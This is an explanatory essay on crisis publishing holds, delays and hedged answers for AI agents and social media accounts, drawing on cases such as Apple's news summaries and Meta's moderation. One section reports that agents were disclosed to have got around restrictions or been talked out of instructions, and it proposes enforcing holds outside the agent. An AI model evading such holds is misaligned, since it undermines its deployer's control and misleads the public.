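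Meta's spokesman Andy Stone apologised that evening and said that very frequent posting, sharing or commenting had triggered the system. The organizers replied that they had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. The next day Stone gave a different explanation, quoted in *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI* (Hutchinson, 2026). He said Meta's security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reading profiles, posts and hashtags. The tool's activity had risen to about four times the usual volume, in intense bursts that resembled bot traffic.

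Some users suspected political censorship, and the change of explanation gave them more reason for doubt. If Stone's second account is right, the system correctly measured a burst of automated traffic but mistook it for an attack. The protest is the obvious reason for the extra reading, though Stone didn't say who was using the tool or why.

The date of the protest was public, so Meta could have expected unusual activity from the account. Exempting the account from security checks that day would have been a mistake, because an attacker might choose the same day. Slowing the tool's requests would have dealt with the traffic and left the account visible. By the time Meta restored the account, the organizers had already lost their audience at the height of the protest.

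The mistake came as Meta was automating more of its moderation. By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026). Meta says its models make 13% fewer errors than people do, but that average is less reassuring if the errors fall on the days when an account matters most. In a separate dispute over Brazil's presidential election, Meta told a court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. At that speed, a review of the No Kings account could have come after the outage ended.

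### Whether a model can judge the moment itself

A language model can read posts rather than only measure their volume. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) argues that an agent must "read the room" before it acts, using its past interactions, its memory and outside observations. This is a reasonable aim. A capable model that knew about the Aurora shooting would very probably have objected to "Good morning, shooters" without anyone first having to update a list of sensitive words.

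A model can recognise that an event has made context unstable only if it has information about the event. *Knowing Isn't Understanding* (2026) argues that current agents treat ignorance as if it were uncertainty. An agent that is uncertain whether a crashed plane was a Boeing or an Airbus can look it up, but an agent with no information about the crash has nothing to prompt a search. ChatGPT was in the second position when it denied that Nicolás Maduro had been captured, apparently without searching.

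A model's confidence gives little warning that its knowledge is out of date. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models about facts such as who coaches a team or leads a government, some of which had changed after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They measured how often each detection method rated a changed fact as more likely to be outdated than an unchanged one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Methods based on the models' confidence, consistency or apparent correctness were right 49% to 56% of the time, while a simple classifier that used the models' internal activity was right 80% to 93% of the time.

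Models contain some information about which of their facts have gone out of date, even when they answer confidently. That could help a chatbot decide when to search. But coaches and prime ministers change at fairly predictable rates, which a model can learn in training, whereas it can't learn from training that a gunman opened fire this evening. Many deployers also rent their models from another company and can't read the models' internal activity.

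A model's own account of how current it is isn't reliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes that models may give a cutoff date that is too early while inventing events from long after their training ended. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that methods for updating the year a model states did not reliably change the year implied by the rest of what it writes. A model could therefore give today's date correctly and still write as if it were two years ago.

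A model that searches the news every few minutes avoids much of this ignorance, but the search results are an outside signal. A clock or an alert should start the search, because the model may have no doubts that would prompt it to look. After an alarm, the model can read the posts behind it and judge whether they affect the agent's messages. With about four alarms a week, this would save staff from investigating every alarm set off by a football final. But Grok had posts about Charlie Kirk's killing to read and still called the video a meme, so a model that can dismiss alarms will sometimes dismiss a real one.

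## When to stop publishing

To stop messages after an alarm, the deployer has to specify which messages the hold covers, what event triggers it, who may order it, and what condition ends it. A museum, for example, might stop scheduled posts and promotional replies, but not closure notices, whenever the police report a fatal attack in its city. The press officer or the night manager may order the hold, and it ends when one of them has reread the whole queue.

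### Holds with a part missing

A company can know about a crisis and still not stop its posts if it has no set trigger for pausing them. In *Why You Need to Suspend Scheduled Tweets When Disaster or Tragedy Strikes*, Hennigan recalls that Eurostar once kept tweeting invitations to take the train to Paris for Christmas while its trains were stuck in the Channel Tunnel for hours. Eurostar must have known about the breakdown, but apparently nobody had made a breakdown a reason to pause the tweets.

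Hennigan advised having someone watch the news and alert a person with the authority to stop the queue, but that person may be hard to reach. Social News Desk's *Pause All Scheduled and Automated Posts for Emergencies or Breaking News* explains that only a team's administrators can use the pause in the company's software, which serves newsrooms and government agencies. This prevents a careless employee from pausing every account, but a junior editor who sees the news at 2 a.m. has to phone someone who can. Northwestern University's *Issues and Emergency Management* tells staff to make sure several people have access to each account.

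A publishing pause can cover too few posts or too many. Optimizely's *Enable or disable publishing* describes a switch that stops a whole organization from posting through its marketing software. But posts already passed to Facebook's own scheduler stay there until someone removes them by hand. The switch also blocks new posts, including safety notices. Vishal's *Avoiding Social Media Disaster 101* describes a pause in Zoho Social that stops scheduled posts but still lets staff publish new ones.

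The condition for resuming publication is the easiest part to forget, because nobody needs it on the first day. The University of Colorado Boulder (2020) described its "social silence", a pause on everything unrelated to current events, as lasting anywhere from an hour to a month. That gives staff freedom, but no way to tell when to resume. ClickDimensions' "Crisis Mode" has the opposite weakness, because someone sets its end time at the start and the news may be worse when the pause ends.

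Ending a hold can also release posts that nobody has reread. In Social News Desk, scheduled posts that come due during a pause stay on hold until someone reschedules or deletes them, but content from its Autopilot feature resumes automatically. CoSchedule's *Pause all scheduled social messages* describes a safer rule, under which missed messages go out only if someone reschedules them.

Pause controls are fairly recent. MarTech's *Most Social Media Management Tools Still Lack “Emergency Stop” Button* reported in November 2015 that one product, Sprinklr, could already stop all outgoing messages, including paid advertisements, with one click or a predefined trigger. Sprout Social announced a pause control for its scheduling tool in *Pause All Scheduled and Queued Messages from Publishing Settings* (2018), and Hootsuite announced one in *Suspend scheduled posts* (2021). A deployer with one of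 these tools still has to decide what should trigger a pause and what should end it.

### The case for stopping by default

If stopping is the default, the queue halts as soon as an alarm goes off, and a person needs a reason to restart it. The argument for this default is that serious errors are more likely in unstable periods, that deployers can recognise those periods in time, and that most messages lose little by waiting. *Open Social Media Strategies*, from the software company GitLab, adds that brands should take up less space on social media during a crisis.

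A made-up example shows how the three premises work together. Suppose that in a real emergency one queued post in 50 would cause serious offence, and that this would harm the company 500 times as much as publishing one post late. If a late post does 1 unit of harm, continuing to publish does an expected 500 ÷ 50 = 10 units per post. Most alarms are false, so suppose only one in five is real. The expected harm of continuing then falls to 2 units per post, which still favours a hold. But if waiting does 100 units of harm, as it might for a notice about a flooded road, the hold does far more harm than good.

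The first premise is almost obviously true for jokes and promotions, whose tone depends on the day's news. It is plausible for factual answers, but the evidence is mainly individual failures. After Charlie Kirk's killing, the misinformation researcher Lisa Fazio told NewsChannel 5 that people who spread disinformation use the confusion after a tragedy to push false stories. That is a good reason to expect more errors, but it doesn't show how many more. The premise is false for ordinary errors such as Air Canada's refund answer, which would have been just as wrong in a quiet week.

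The second premise depends on how often the triggering event occurs. By 27 March 2023, the United States had had more mass shootings that year than days, according to PRNEWS's *An Increase in National Crises Causes Communicators to Reconsider When to Pause* (2023). If shootings happen at random times and average one a day, an account that stops publishing for 24 hours after each one will be silent 63% of the time (1 − *e*⁻¹). A four-hour pause would reduce that to 15%.

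A company that wants to publish at all cannot pause after every killing. Few companies would want to write down a minimum number of deaths for a pause, but without one, whoever is on duty has to decide.

The third premise fails most clearly for safety information. Agorapulse, which sells a scheduling tool, cites the Oregon Department of Forestry, which posted warnings and updates several times a day during wildfires. A pause would have stopped the posts people most needed. Northwestern handles this by telling its departments to stop posting in an emergency while one central office issues safety information. This also keeps a department's outdated message from contradicting the current one.

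Travel disruption is similar, because a notice that the last train leaves at nine is useless if it is published at ten. People already in conversation with a chatbot are another exception. A passenger halfway through changing a flight may have given up the old seat before getting the new one, so the airline should let the chatbot finish the change or pass it to staff. When xAI suspended Grok's replies in July 2025, most users probably lost little more than a convenience. An airline doing the same in a storm would at least need to leave a fixed message with a phone number and a link to current notices.

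Stopping by default makes sense for jokes, promotions and anything else that can run next week. For messages that people may act on within hours, the deployer should stop only for a specific reason, such as evidence that the messages are wrong.

### How audiences judge silence

Silence may also offend people. On Blackout Tuesday, 2 June 2020, many companies showed support for the Black Lives Matter movement by replacing their Instagram content with a black square. The campaign did not run on Twitter. In *When Corporate Silence Is Costly*, Qin, Luo and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study fashion companies (312 of them, according to a 2026 summary from Temple University). They compared changes in each company's Instagram and Twitter followings, so that anything affecting both accounts equally would cancel out.

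Over the next month, companies that had not taken part gained Instagram followers about 33% more slowly than the comparison predicted, and their posts got about 12% fewer likes. The effect was larger when similar companies had taken part and smaller for companies that served a narrow market. A 33% fall in growth is a much smaller loss than a third of a company's followers, but it is still substantial.

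However, "silence" in this study means not joining the campaign. A company that spent the day advertising shoes counted as silent, while one that replaced its usual content with a black square did not. The companies that joined were closer to observing a hold, though they also made a statement. The result suggests that ignoring a highly visible campaign is risky, but it is weak evidence about a company that stops posting after a plane crash.

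Li, Montgomery and Mousavi (2022), in *Taking a Stand or Standing Back*, also tested brands that ignored a public issue. In one experiment, 379 Americans saw an ordinary tweet from either Starbucks or the hamburger chain Wendy's. Half of them first read six tweets about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment. Starbucks's average rating was 5.05 among people who hadn't read the #MeToo tweets and 4.37 among those who had. For Wendy's, the ratings were 4.95 and 5.07, which did not differ significantly.

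Li and colleagues attribute this to the relationship people have with each brand. In an earlier test, people expected more social responsibility from Starbucks. Another experiment, with 264 bank customers, used the same invented bank throughout. People rated it 5.78 when its description suggested a caring relationship with customers and 6.12 when it suggested a purely commercial one. If the explanation is right, people may judge a company more harshly for a cheerful post at the wrong time if its chatbot has a warm, friendly personality. But the bank and Starbucks both posted as usual, so these experiments don't measure the harm of going quiet.

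Expectations also mattered in a dispute over Georgia's 2021 voting law. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does Corporate Silence Backfire* describes Tyler Wry and Christopher Bruno's analysis of more than 18,000 social media posts criticising large American companies. Criticism was about 19% higher when the belief that a company had a responsibility to speak was moderately stronger, and about 43% higher when people also expected it to speak because of its record. Companies that spoke only after being criticised drew fresh attacks from both sides. A company that plans to comment should therefore not use a publishing hold to delay deciding what to say.

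People may want a company to take a side on political causes such as voting laws and #MeToo. Disasters are different, and there is less research on them. In *Organizational Social Media Mourning*, Moore, Pritchard and Filak (2023) sought people who had lost someone in a public tragedy and mourned on social media. They interviewed 16 people and held four focus groups with another 52. The mourners welcomed plain sympathy and practical help from companies, such as the location of a place to leave donations. They resented sales promotions and self-praise, and some said they would boycott companies that posted either.

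Moore and colleagues warn that silence may suggest a company doesn't care, but this seems to be their inference, since they asked about posts people had seen. Most participants came from the American South, and about half were students. Someone who has never posted about a tragedy may not mind if an unrelated business says nothing.

*Speak up! brands' responsiveness matters* (Garcia-Collart, 2023) reports two studies, with a total of 490 people, in which participants responded better at the start of a crisis to messages about the crisis than to ordinary marketing. Two days after a gunman killed ten people in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, Morning Consult polled 1,702 registered US voters, and 61% said companies probably or definitely should condemn the shooting, according to the Institute for Public Relations. But it is easy to agree with a pollster that companies should speak, and far fewer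 people may notice which companies didn't.

The evidence against continuing promotion is therefore stronger than the evidence against going quiet. A direct test would show four groups of people different responses by the same brand to the same disaster: no posts, condolences, advertising as usual, or a short notice that the account had paused. Until someone runs that test, a company with nothing useful to add can reasonably stay quiet after most disasters. Silence is riskier if the event involves the company's own business or customers, or if its competitors have all spoken.

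### The death of Queen Elizabeth II

Queen Elizabeth II died on 8 September 2022, and Britain began ten days of mourning the next day. In its guidance, the government said there was "no set way" to mark her death on social media and that organizations might wish to review their planned content (quoted in Harrington, 2022, *Brands urged to 'read the room' as UK mourns*). Every company therefore had to decide for itself how to pause its posts.

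After the Queen died in 2022, many UK organizations announced that they would suspend their social media, according to Moore and colleagues. Others posted tributes and regretted it. The Drum's *‘Can’t believe I found out this way’* (2022) collected mocking responses to the tributes, including some to a CrossFit workout in the Queen's honour with a one-minute silent rest. The sex-toy retailer Ann Summers linked its tribute to a website that was still selling lubricant.

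Publishers and broadcasters stopped running advertisements after the Queen died. MediaPost's *British Newspapers, Other Media Observe Ad Blackouts In Honor Of The Queen* quotes a statement from Mail Metro Media, the *Daily Mail*'s advertising business, that it would run no commercial advertisements in print or online for at least 24 hours, except tributes to the Queen. The scope was clear, but the exception was risky given what other companies were posting as tributes. Some newspapers extended their blackouts into the following week. ITV and Channel 4 gradually brought advertising back to their main channels, Prolific North reported. This let them resume some business without running commercials beside coverage of a royal procession.

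Some holds went much too far. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, organizations cancelled, postponed or toned down hospital appointments, other people's funerals and an organ-donation campaign. Someone clearing a calendar may see an organ-donation campaign as routine publicity, but stopping it could prevent it from reaching a donor who would have saved a life.

Broadcasters had years to prepare. *Black clothes, sad music and Cold War–era alarms* (Taylor, 2022) describes a plan that included presenters' clothes, music, replacement programmes and an alarm system called Rats. The palace would confirm the death, so nobody had to infer it from a surge of posts, and staff had rehearsed what to do next. A company can copy this on a small scale by writing a plain service notice in advance, so that its staff don't have to choose between posting nothing and posting the usual jokes.

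The method works best when everyone knows that an event will come and who will announce it. A plane crash has no official announcer equivalent to the palace, at least in the first minutes. The company can plan its steps for a crash in advance, but not the wording of its messages.

### Circuit breakers

American stock exchanges halt trading under a rule that leaves almost nothing to judgement. The rule depends on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. These two halts apply only before 3:25 p.m. Eastern time, but a fall of 20% ends trading for the day whenever it happens. The 7% threshold stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

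Even a precise threshold can be badly placed. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when the market fell 5%, and for the rest of the day when it fell 7%. On 7 January the market hit both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the system that evening. A common explanation is that after the first halt, investors rushed to sell before the second could stop them.

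Deployers can copy the practice of writing the rule before a crisis, when nobody is embarrassed or frightened. But they have no equivalent of the index, whose closing price everyone accepts, to measure whether a joke has become cruel.

A market halt also applies to everyone, so no trader loses business to a rival by stopping. A company that pauses alone can lose attention to competitors that carry on, and its followers may wonder why it has gone quiet. The advertising blackout after the Queen's death was more like a market halt because most large media companies took part.

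The fixed 15-minute halt suits markets because traders can use the time to read the news and reconsider their orders. Grief and rumours last for unpredictable lengths of time. If a company's queue of scheduled posts restarted automatically 15 minutes after a bombing, it would publish while the public still knew almost nothing. A fixed time is better used as a deadline for someone to review the hold, with the queue staying closed if nobody does.

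### Apple's news summaries

Apple used a hold in January 2025 to stop a faulty AI feature. The feature combined several notifications from an app into one short summary on an iPhone's lock screen. Its summaries of BBC alerts looked as if the BBC had written them. In December 2024, the BBC sent an alert about an angry outburst outside court by Luigi Mangione, who was accused of killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson. The BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts* showed that Apple's summary read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself".

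The BBC complained, but the errors continued. On 3 January, hours before the world darts championship final, a summary of a story about Luke Littler's semi-final gave him as the champion. Later that day another summary read "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay". Nadal is Spanish, and the story was about a Brazilian player, Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, according to the BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final*.

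Apple first replied to the BBC's complaint on 6 January, promising a clearer label. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, objected that a label would leave readers to work out which headlines were true. Later that month, Apple made the summaries "temporarily unavailable" for apps in its News & Entertainment category, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reported. Summaries for other apps continued, displayed in italics.

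These were ordinary errors, since the original headlines were clear and the software garbled them. A hold was still the right response while Apple had no fix, and readers lost little because they could see the publishers' own headlines instead. The hold came late because Apple apparently had no rule for when to stop. A ProPublica journalist had already pointed out in November that a summary of *New York Times* alerts falsely reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister. If Apple had decided to stop after a second false headline about a named person, it would have ended the summaries in December after the Mangione error, before the errors about Littler and Nadal.

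Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of a false headline, which no test can establish. Apple promised only unspecified improvements. A measurable limit on the error rate would be a middle ground. If testers checked 3,000 summaries and found no false ones, the error rate would very probably be below 1 in 1,000, because a feature that got 1 in 1,000 wrong would pass this test only 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Even then, a million summaries could contain almost 1,000 errors, so Apple would still need the label.

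Apple brought the news summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025. Users could choose whether to have them and could report errors. Apple put the summaries in italics and labeled them "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025). Anyone who turned them on saw a red warning that a summary "may change the meaning of original headlines" (reproduced in 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*).

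The feature then went to all users with iOS 26. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* noted that Apple said little about what it had changed. The article's writer used to see about one wrong summary a week and could not recall any since the return. That is encouraging, but it is one person's memory. Apple could have published an error rate.

### Why the publishing system should enforce the hold

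An agent told by its deployer to post nothing promotional until further notice may still post promotions. Users may talk it out of the instruction, or it may decide that a particular message isn't promotional or that the emergency is over. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed cases in which their agents had got around restrictions.

The publishing system can enforce the hold without relying on the agent. The agent sends each message to a separate program, and only that program has the password for the public account. During a hold, the program stores each message as a draft, so any mistake the agent makes about the emergency doesn't reach the public.

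The exceptions need the same protection. If the agent can get a message through by labelling it a safety notice, the hold depends on the agent's judgement again. A person should approve the wording of exempt messages in advance, or staff should send them through a separate account. This will block some useful answers that a good model would have classified correctly, which is usually acceptable for a few hours if the fixed message lists other places to get help.

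The agent's judgement is still useful for starting a hold. An agent that notices users talking about a death could be allowed to stop its own jokes at once but not to resume them. Hostile users might learn to trigger this for fun, so the system should alert a person each time and stop only the jokes.

The deployer should also test the switch on an ordinary day, with a harmless post waiting in every queue. If one of them is still published, the switch doesn't cover some scheduler or forgotten account, and it is much better to find that out in a test than during a real event.

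## How long to wait before answering

At 2 p.m., after a landslide, a passenger asks a railway's chatbot whether the 6 p.m. train will run. The railway plans to publish a revised timetable at 3 p.m., so the chatbot can reasonably ask the passenger to check back then. Unlike a hold, this delay applies to one message and has a set end. It makes sense only because better information is on the way.

The deployer also has to decide what the software should do if no new information arrives before the wait ends, because publishing the original draft anyway would make the wait pointless.

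### Weighing an error against another hour

A simple formula shows what the length of a delay depends on. Let *p*₀ be the chance that the answer is wrong if the agent gives it now, and *k* the rate at which that chance falls as information arrives. After *t* hours, the chance of error is *p*₀*e*⁻ᵏᵗ. Let *H* be the harm an error would do, and *c* the cost of each hour of waiting, in the same units. The expected loss is

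*p*₀*e*⁻ᵏᵗ*H* + *ct*.

The first term shrinks with time and the second grows. Waiting pays for as long as the first shrinks faster than the second grows, and the two rates are equal when *kp*₀*He*⁻ᵏᵗ = *c*. Solving for *t* gives the best wait:

*t* = (1 ÷ *k*) × ln(*kp*₀*H* ÷ *c*).

This applies only if *kp*₀*H* is larger than *c*. Otherwise even the first minute of waiting does more harm than it prevents, and the agent should answer at once.

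Suppose a news bot has an unconfirmed report that a factory fire has injured nobody. The chance of error is 30% (*p*₀ = 0.3) and halves about every 83 minutes (*k* = 0.5 per hour). An error would do 100 units of harm, and each hour of silence does 2. At first, waiting reduces the expected harm from error by 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 units an hour, far more than the 2 units it adds. The best wait is 2 × ln 7.5, or about four hours, when that reduction has slowed to 2 units an hour. Waiting that long lowers the total expected harm from 30 units to about 12.

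For an evacuation notice, an hour's silence might add 20 units of loss. That is more than the 15 units the wait would prevent, so the agent should speak at once. Waiting four hours would raise the expected loss to about 85 units.

But urgency alone doesn't determine the best wait, because a false evacuation notice can send people onto a burning road. If an error would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the best wait is four hours again. In a real fire, the harm from silence would increase as the flames came closer, but the formula treats it as constant.

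With the factory figures, the best wait is longest when the facts become clear at a moderate speed. It peaks at about five and a half hours, when *k* is 0.18. If the facts become clear much faster (*k* = 2), the best wait falls to 1.7 hours. If they barely improve (*k* = 0.05), it falls to zero, because waiting would improve the answer too little to justify the delay. The bot would then publish a claim with a 30% chance of being wrong. This is poor advice, and it results from letting the bot choose only between giving the full answer now and giving it later, when it could also say less.

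### What a few seconds can catch

Radio and television stations often delay live programmes by several seconds so that someone can cut an obscenity before it goes out. The delay works because that person can recognise an obscenity from the words alone.

A delay of a few seconds does little to settle a disputed fact, however, because reporters need longer than that to reach the hospital. At the rate in the factory example, waiting seven seconds lowers the chance of error from 30% to 29.97%.

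Software needs only a few seconds to check the finished text and look for new emergency alerts, but the police or reporters need hours or days to find out whether an accusation of murder is true.

### Errors that do not fade smoothly

The formula assumes that errors become steadily less likely, but early figures can stay badly wrong through several revisions. *Developing and Testing the Automated Post-Event Earthquake Loss Estimation and Visualisation (APE-ELEV)* (2013) followed the alerts issued after the Tohoku earthquake in Japan on 11 March 2011. By the fifth alert, 2 hours 44 minutes after the earthquake, the magnitude estimate was 8.9 and the estimated losses had risen about eightfold from earlier alerts. The seventh alert, more than four days after the earthquake, put the magnitude at 9.0. An agent that waited only for the first revisions could still have published a figure far too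 low.

Some early estimates tend to be wrong in a known direction. *Limiting the effects of earthquakes on gravitational-wave interferometers* (2016), which studied earthquake warnings for very sensitive physics instruments, found that first magnitude estimates for strong earthquakes were typically too low. Agencies issue these estimates before all seismic stations have reported. An agent can therefore publish the first magnitude of a strong earthquake immediately and add that such figures often rise.

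Other facts become public all at once. In July 2024, an attacker killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, England. Police said later that day that they had arrested a 17-year-old male, but they did not name him until three days later, when legal restrictions based on his age ended, according to BBC News' *MPs reject two-tier policing claims in 2024 riots* (2025). An agent that waited one day to name him would have known hardly more than one that answered immediately.

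When information arrives all at once, the agent can compare its full benefit with the total loss from waiting. If an official statement would reduce the chance of error from 30% to 3%, it saves 27 units in the factory example. Waiting loses 2 units an hour, so the statement is worth waiting up to 13.5 hours for. The railway's timetable is due in an hour and is well worth the wait. If a name isn't due for three days, the agent should reply immediately that the police haven't released it.

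A claim can become less likely to be true the longer it goes unconfirmed. For *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2016) collected 330 Twitter threads about rumours connected with nine news events, including a siege in Sydney and the Germanwings plane crash. Journalists on the team followed the events and marked the tweet that settled each rumour, where they could find one. True rumours took a median of about two hours to settle, and false ones took more than 14. False rumours may take longer because it is often harder to prove that something didn't happen than to confirm that it did.

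Of the threads with a known outcome, 70% were about true rumours. For a rough estimate, suppose there are 70 true rumours and 30 false ones, and each kind is settled at a steady rate with those medians. After four hours, about 18 true ones and 25 false ones remain open, so the share of false rumours among the open ones has risen from 30% to almost 60%. The exact figure is uncertain, because the journalists could date the resolution of only 129 threads, all from 2014 and 2015. But if the delay ends without confirmation, an agent should trust the claim less than it did at the start.

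### What people hear in the meantime

While an agent waits, other accounts keep posting. On the day of the Southport attack, someone tweeted a false identity for the attacker. People retweeted it thousands of times and millions saw it, The Independent reported, but the police didn't say it was false until the next day. The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee's *Police response to the 2024 summer disorder* (2025) found that the lack of information had created a "vacuum". Riots followed in several towns. Police forces and the Home Office called misinformation about the suspect a "significant factor" in the spread of the riots.

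Rules meant to protect a fair trial had made the police cautious about what they could correct. A chatbot would not have had the suspect's name, but on the first day it could have reported the arrest and the suspect's age, and said that the police had named nobody. Once the police denied the rumour, it could have passed on the denial without waiting two more days for the real name.

Gordon Allport, a psychologist who studied wartime rumours, proposed that the amount of rumour depends on the importance of the subject multiplied by the ambiguity of the evidence. A clear statement about an attack can reduce the ambiguity, though not the importance. Allport found that 69% of a group of students believed American losses at Pearl Harbor were greater than officially stated. Five days later, after President Roosevelt had given a speech on the subject, 46% of a similar group still believed this. It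 is hard to say how much of the drop the speech caused, because there was no comparison group that had missed it.

Users don't reliably correct rumours themselves. Zubiaga and colleagues cite research that found tweets against false rumours were about as common as tweets supporting them after a 2010 earthquake in Chile. After the Boston Marathon bombing, however, three false rumours had 44, 18 and 5 supporting tweets for every tweet against them.

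Waiting also does the most harm at the beginning. In the 2014–15 threads, tweets about an unsettled rumour drew a burst of retweets that faded in less than 20 minutes. Suppose the factory bot loses 15 units by missing the first half-hour, when most people are looking, and 1 unit for each later hour. Its expected loss is 30 if it answers at once, about 38 after a half-hour wait, and about 23 after a four-hour wait. The half-hour wait is the worst of the three because the bot misses most of the audience and learns very little.

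Formal corrections on X also usually come too late for that audience. In *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), posts received their first helpful Community Note after a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7 hours. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) puts the average delay at more than 24 hours. The samples differ, but all of these delays are far longer than 20 minutes. According to *Needs More Ratings* (2026), notes have historically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened.

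For health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) found that the first note took a median of six to seven hours to appear, and users took about as long again to reach a verdict on it. AI note writers, which X has allowed since July 2025, can shorten the wait for a note but not the time users take to judge it. Most proposed notes are never shown publicly, so an agent shouldn't take the absence of a note as a sign that a post is accurate.

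Ordinary replies arrive much faster than Community Notes. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025) found that misleading posts received their first fact-checking reply after a median of six minutes, so an agent that waits ten minutes could often read one before answering. But 79% of the posts that never had a note also drew such a reply within two hours, so a single objection is weak evidence that a post is misleading, though it does give the agent a reason to look for better evidence.

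A quick answer is also risky because other people may use it as a source. A Utah sheriff's office, for example, reposted a photograph that Grok had altered. Zubiaga and colleagues found that news organizations' early posts looked certain and well supported but often contained unverified claims that started false rumours. The harm *H* is therefore larger for an account people trust than for an obscure one, even if both publish the same sentence.

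### Answering at once, within limits

An agent can avoid much of this dilemma by immediately publishing what is settled, who confirmed it and when, what is still unknown, and when to check again. After a collision in a railway tunnel, it might say: "As of 3:40 p.m., the fire service has confirmed four deaths. It has not said what caused the collision. Its next briefing is at 5 p.m."

This also reduces the loss from waiting for the rest. In the factory example, suppose an immediate partial answer reduces the loss per further hour of waiting from 2 units to 0.5. The best wait for the full answer then rises from four hours to almost seven. If the partial answer has a 2% chance of an equally harmful error, the total expected loss is about 6 units, half the loss from waiting in silence.

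Any date given in an answer has to be the date of the information, not the date of the answer. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a guide from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), describes Microsoft's Copilot saying that NATO had 30 members. Copilot had accurately cited a Canadian article from 2023, but Sweden had since joined and the total was 32. Adding the date of the answer would have made the old figure look current, while "according to a 2023 article" would have warned readers that it might be out of date.

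Waiting doesn't help if the chatbot misreads a current source. In May 2025, ChatGPT told a Finnish broadcaster's evaluators that Francis was still the Pope, although the page it cited reported his death and named his successor.

Dated answers suit death tolls. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) asked four chatbots how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake had happened about two months before the test, so waiting a few hours to answer would not have solved the problem. A chatbot can still pick up an early toll long after officials have replaced it.

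Naming a source helps only if the source supports the claim. In the BBC news test by Suzgun and colleagues, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its responses but ranked fifth of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro gave links least often and ranked third. Only 23 of the 1,497 errors came from losing an important qualifier, such as the difference between "proposed" and "enacted". That is encouraging for partial answers, which depend on qualifiers, but the test mostly measured choices among fixed options, not the wording of replies.

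The agent also has to decide which doubts to mention. *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces a developer's rule that a model should express uncertainty "whenever doing so would (or should) influence the user's behavior". Under this rule, an agent that is unsure whether a road is open should say so in its first sentence, but it needn't mention doubt about the colour of the train. If every sentence carries a warning, readers can't tell which one matters. The toolkit lists both an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate news questions as faults.

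Even an accurate statement about a rumour, such as "There is no evidence that John Smith did it", spreads John Smith's name. If nobody has asked about him, the agent should say only that the police have named no suspect.

It is less clear how people react when a chatbot states its uncertainty. The EBU report cites a BBC survey in which just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately. Those people are unlikely to question an answer on their own, so the agent should state its doubts. But the survey measured general trust in AI summaries, so it doesn't show whether someone who reads "as of 3:40 p.m." will check again later or switch to a chatbot that sounds more certain. A deployer could find out by giving time-stamped answers to half its users and comparing how many in each group return for the update.

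### Whether models hold back when they should

A partial answer requires the model to recognise what it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 20 language models with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. These included questions with no known answer, questions with false premises and "stale" questions, whose answers might have changed since training. An expression of doubt or a partial answer counted as abstaining, so the models didn't have to refuse outright.

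Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it. These reasoning models often gave a definite final answer even when their written reasoning included doubts. On one set of stale questions, models that answered more questions correctly elsewhere tended to abstain less often when they should have.

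These results are a reason for caution about choosing a news bot by its general ability, but the tested models, such as GPT-4o and o1, are now old. An automatic judge, which was 88% accurate on a checked sample, also identified the abstentions. Abstaining was the right response to stale questions only because the model's knowledge was out of date, so a chatbot that searches the web can answer many of them.

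Later work suggests that models often have doubts that their answers leave out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had some internal grasp of whether a problem was solvable but didn't indicate this in their answers. If that also holds for news, developers may be able to improve abstention without adding to what the models know. One possible method is rewarding efficient reasoning, which improved abstention on questions with missing information in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

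Another option is to train a model to write "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) evaluated a model trained this way on 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% were unanswerable. The answerable ones matter because a model that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score. But sorting questions into answerable and unanswerable leaves out a common case for a news bot, where the answer exists but the bot hasn't found it. In that case, "I couldn't find a confirmed figure" is more accurate than "nobody knows".

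Commercial chatbots refused only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%) in the EBU study, down from 3% in the BBC's earlier round. Some of that drop may be justified, since the share of answers to the BBC with significant problems also fell, from 51% to 37%. But chatbots with significant problems in more than a third of their answers should probably decline more than one question in 200. Grok, which typically replies within a minute, also rarely declines to give a verdict.

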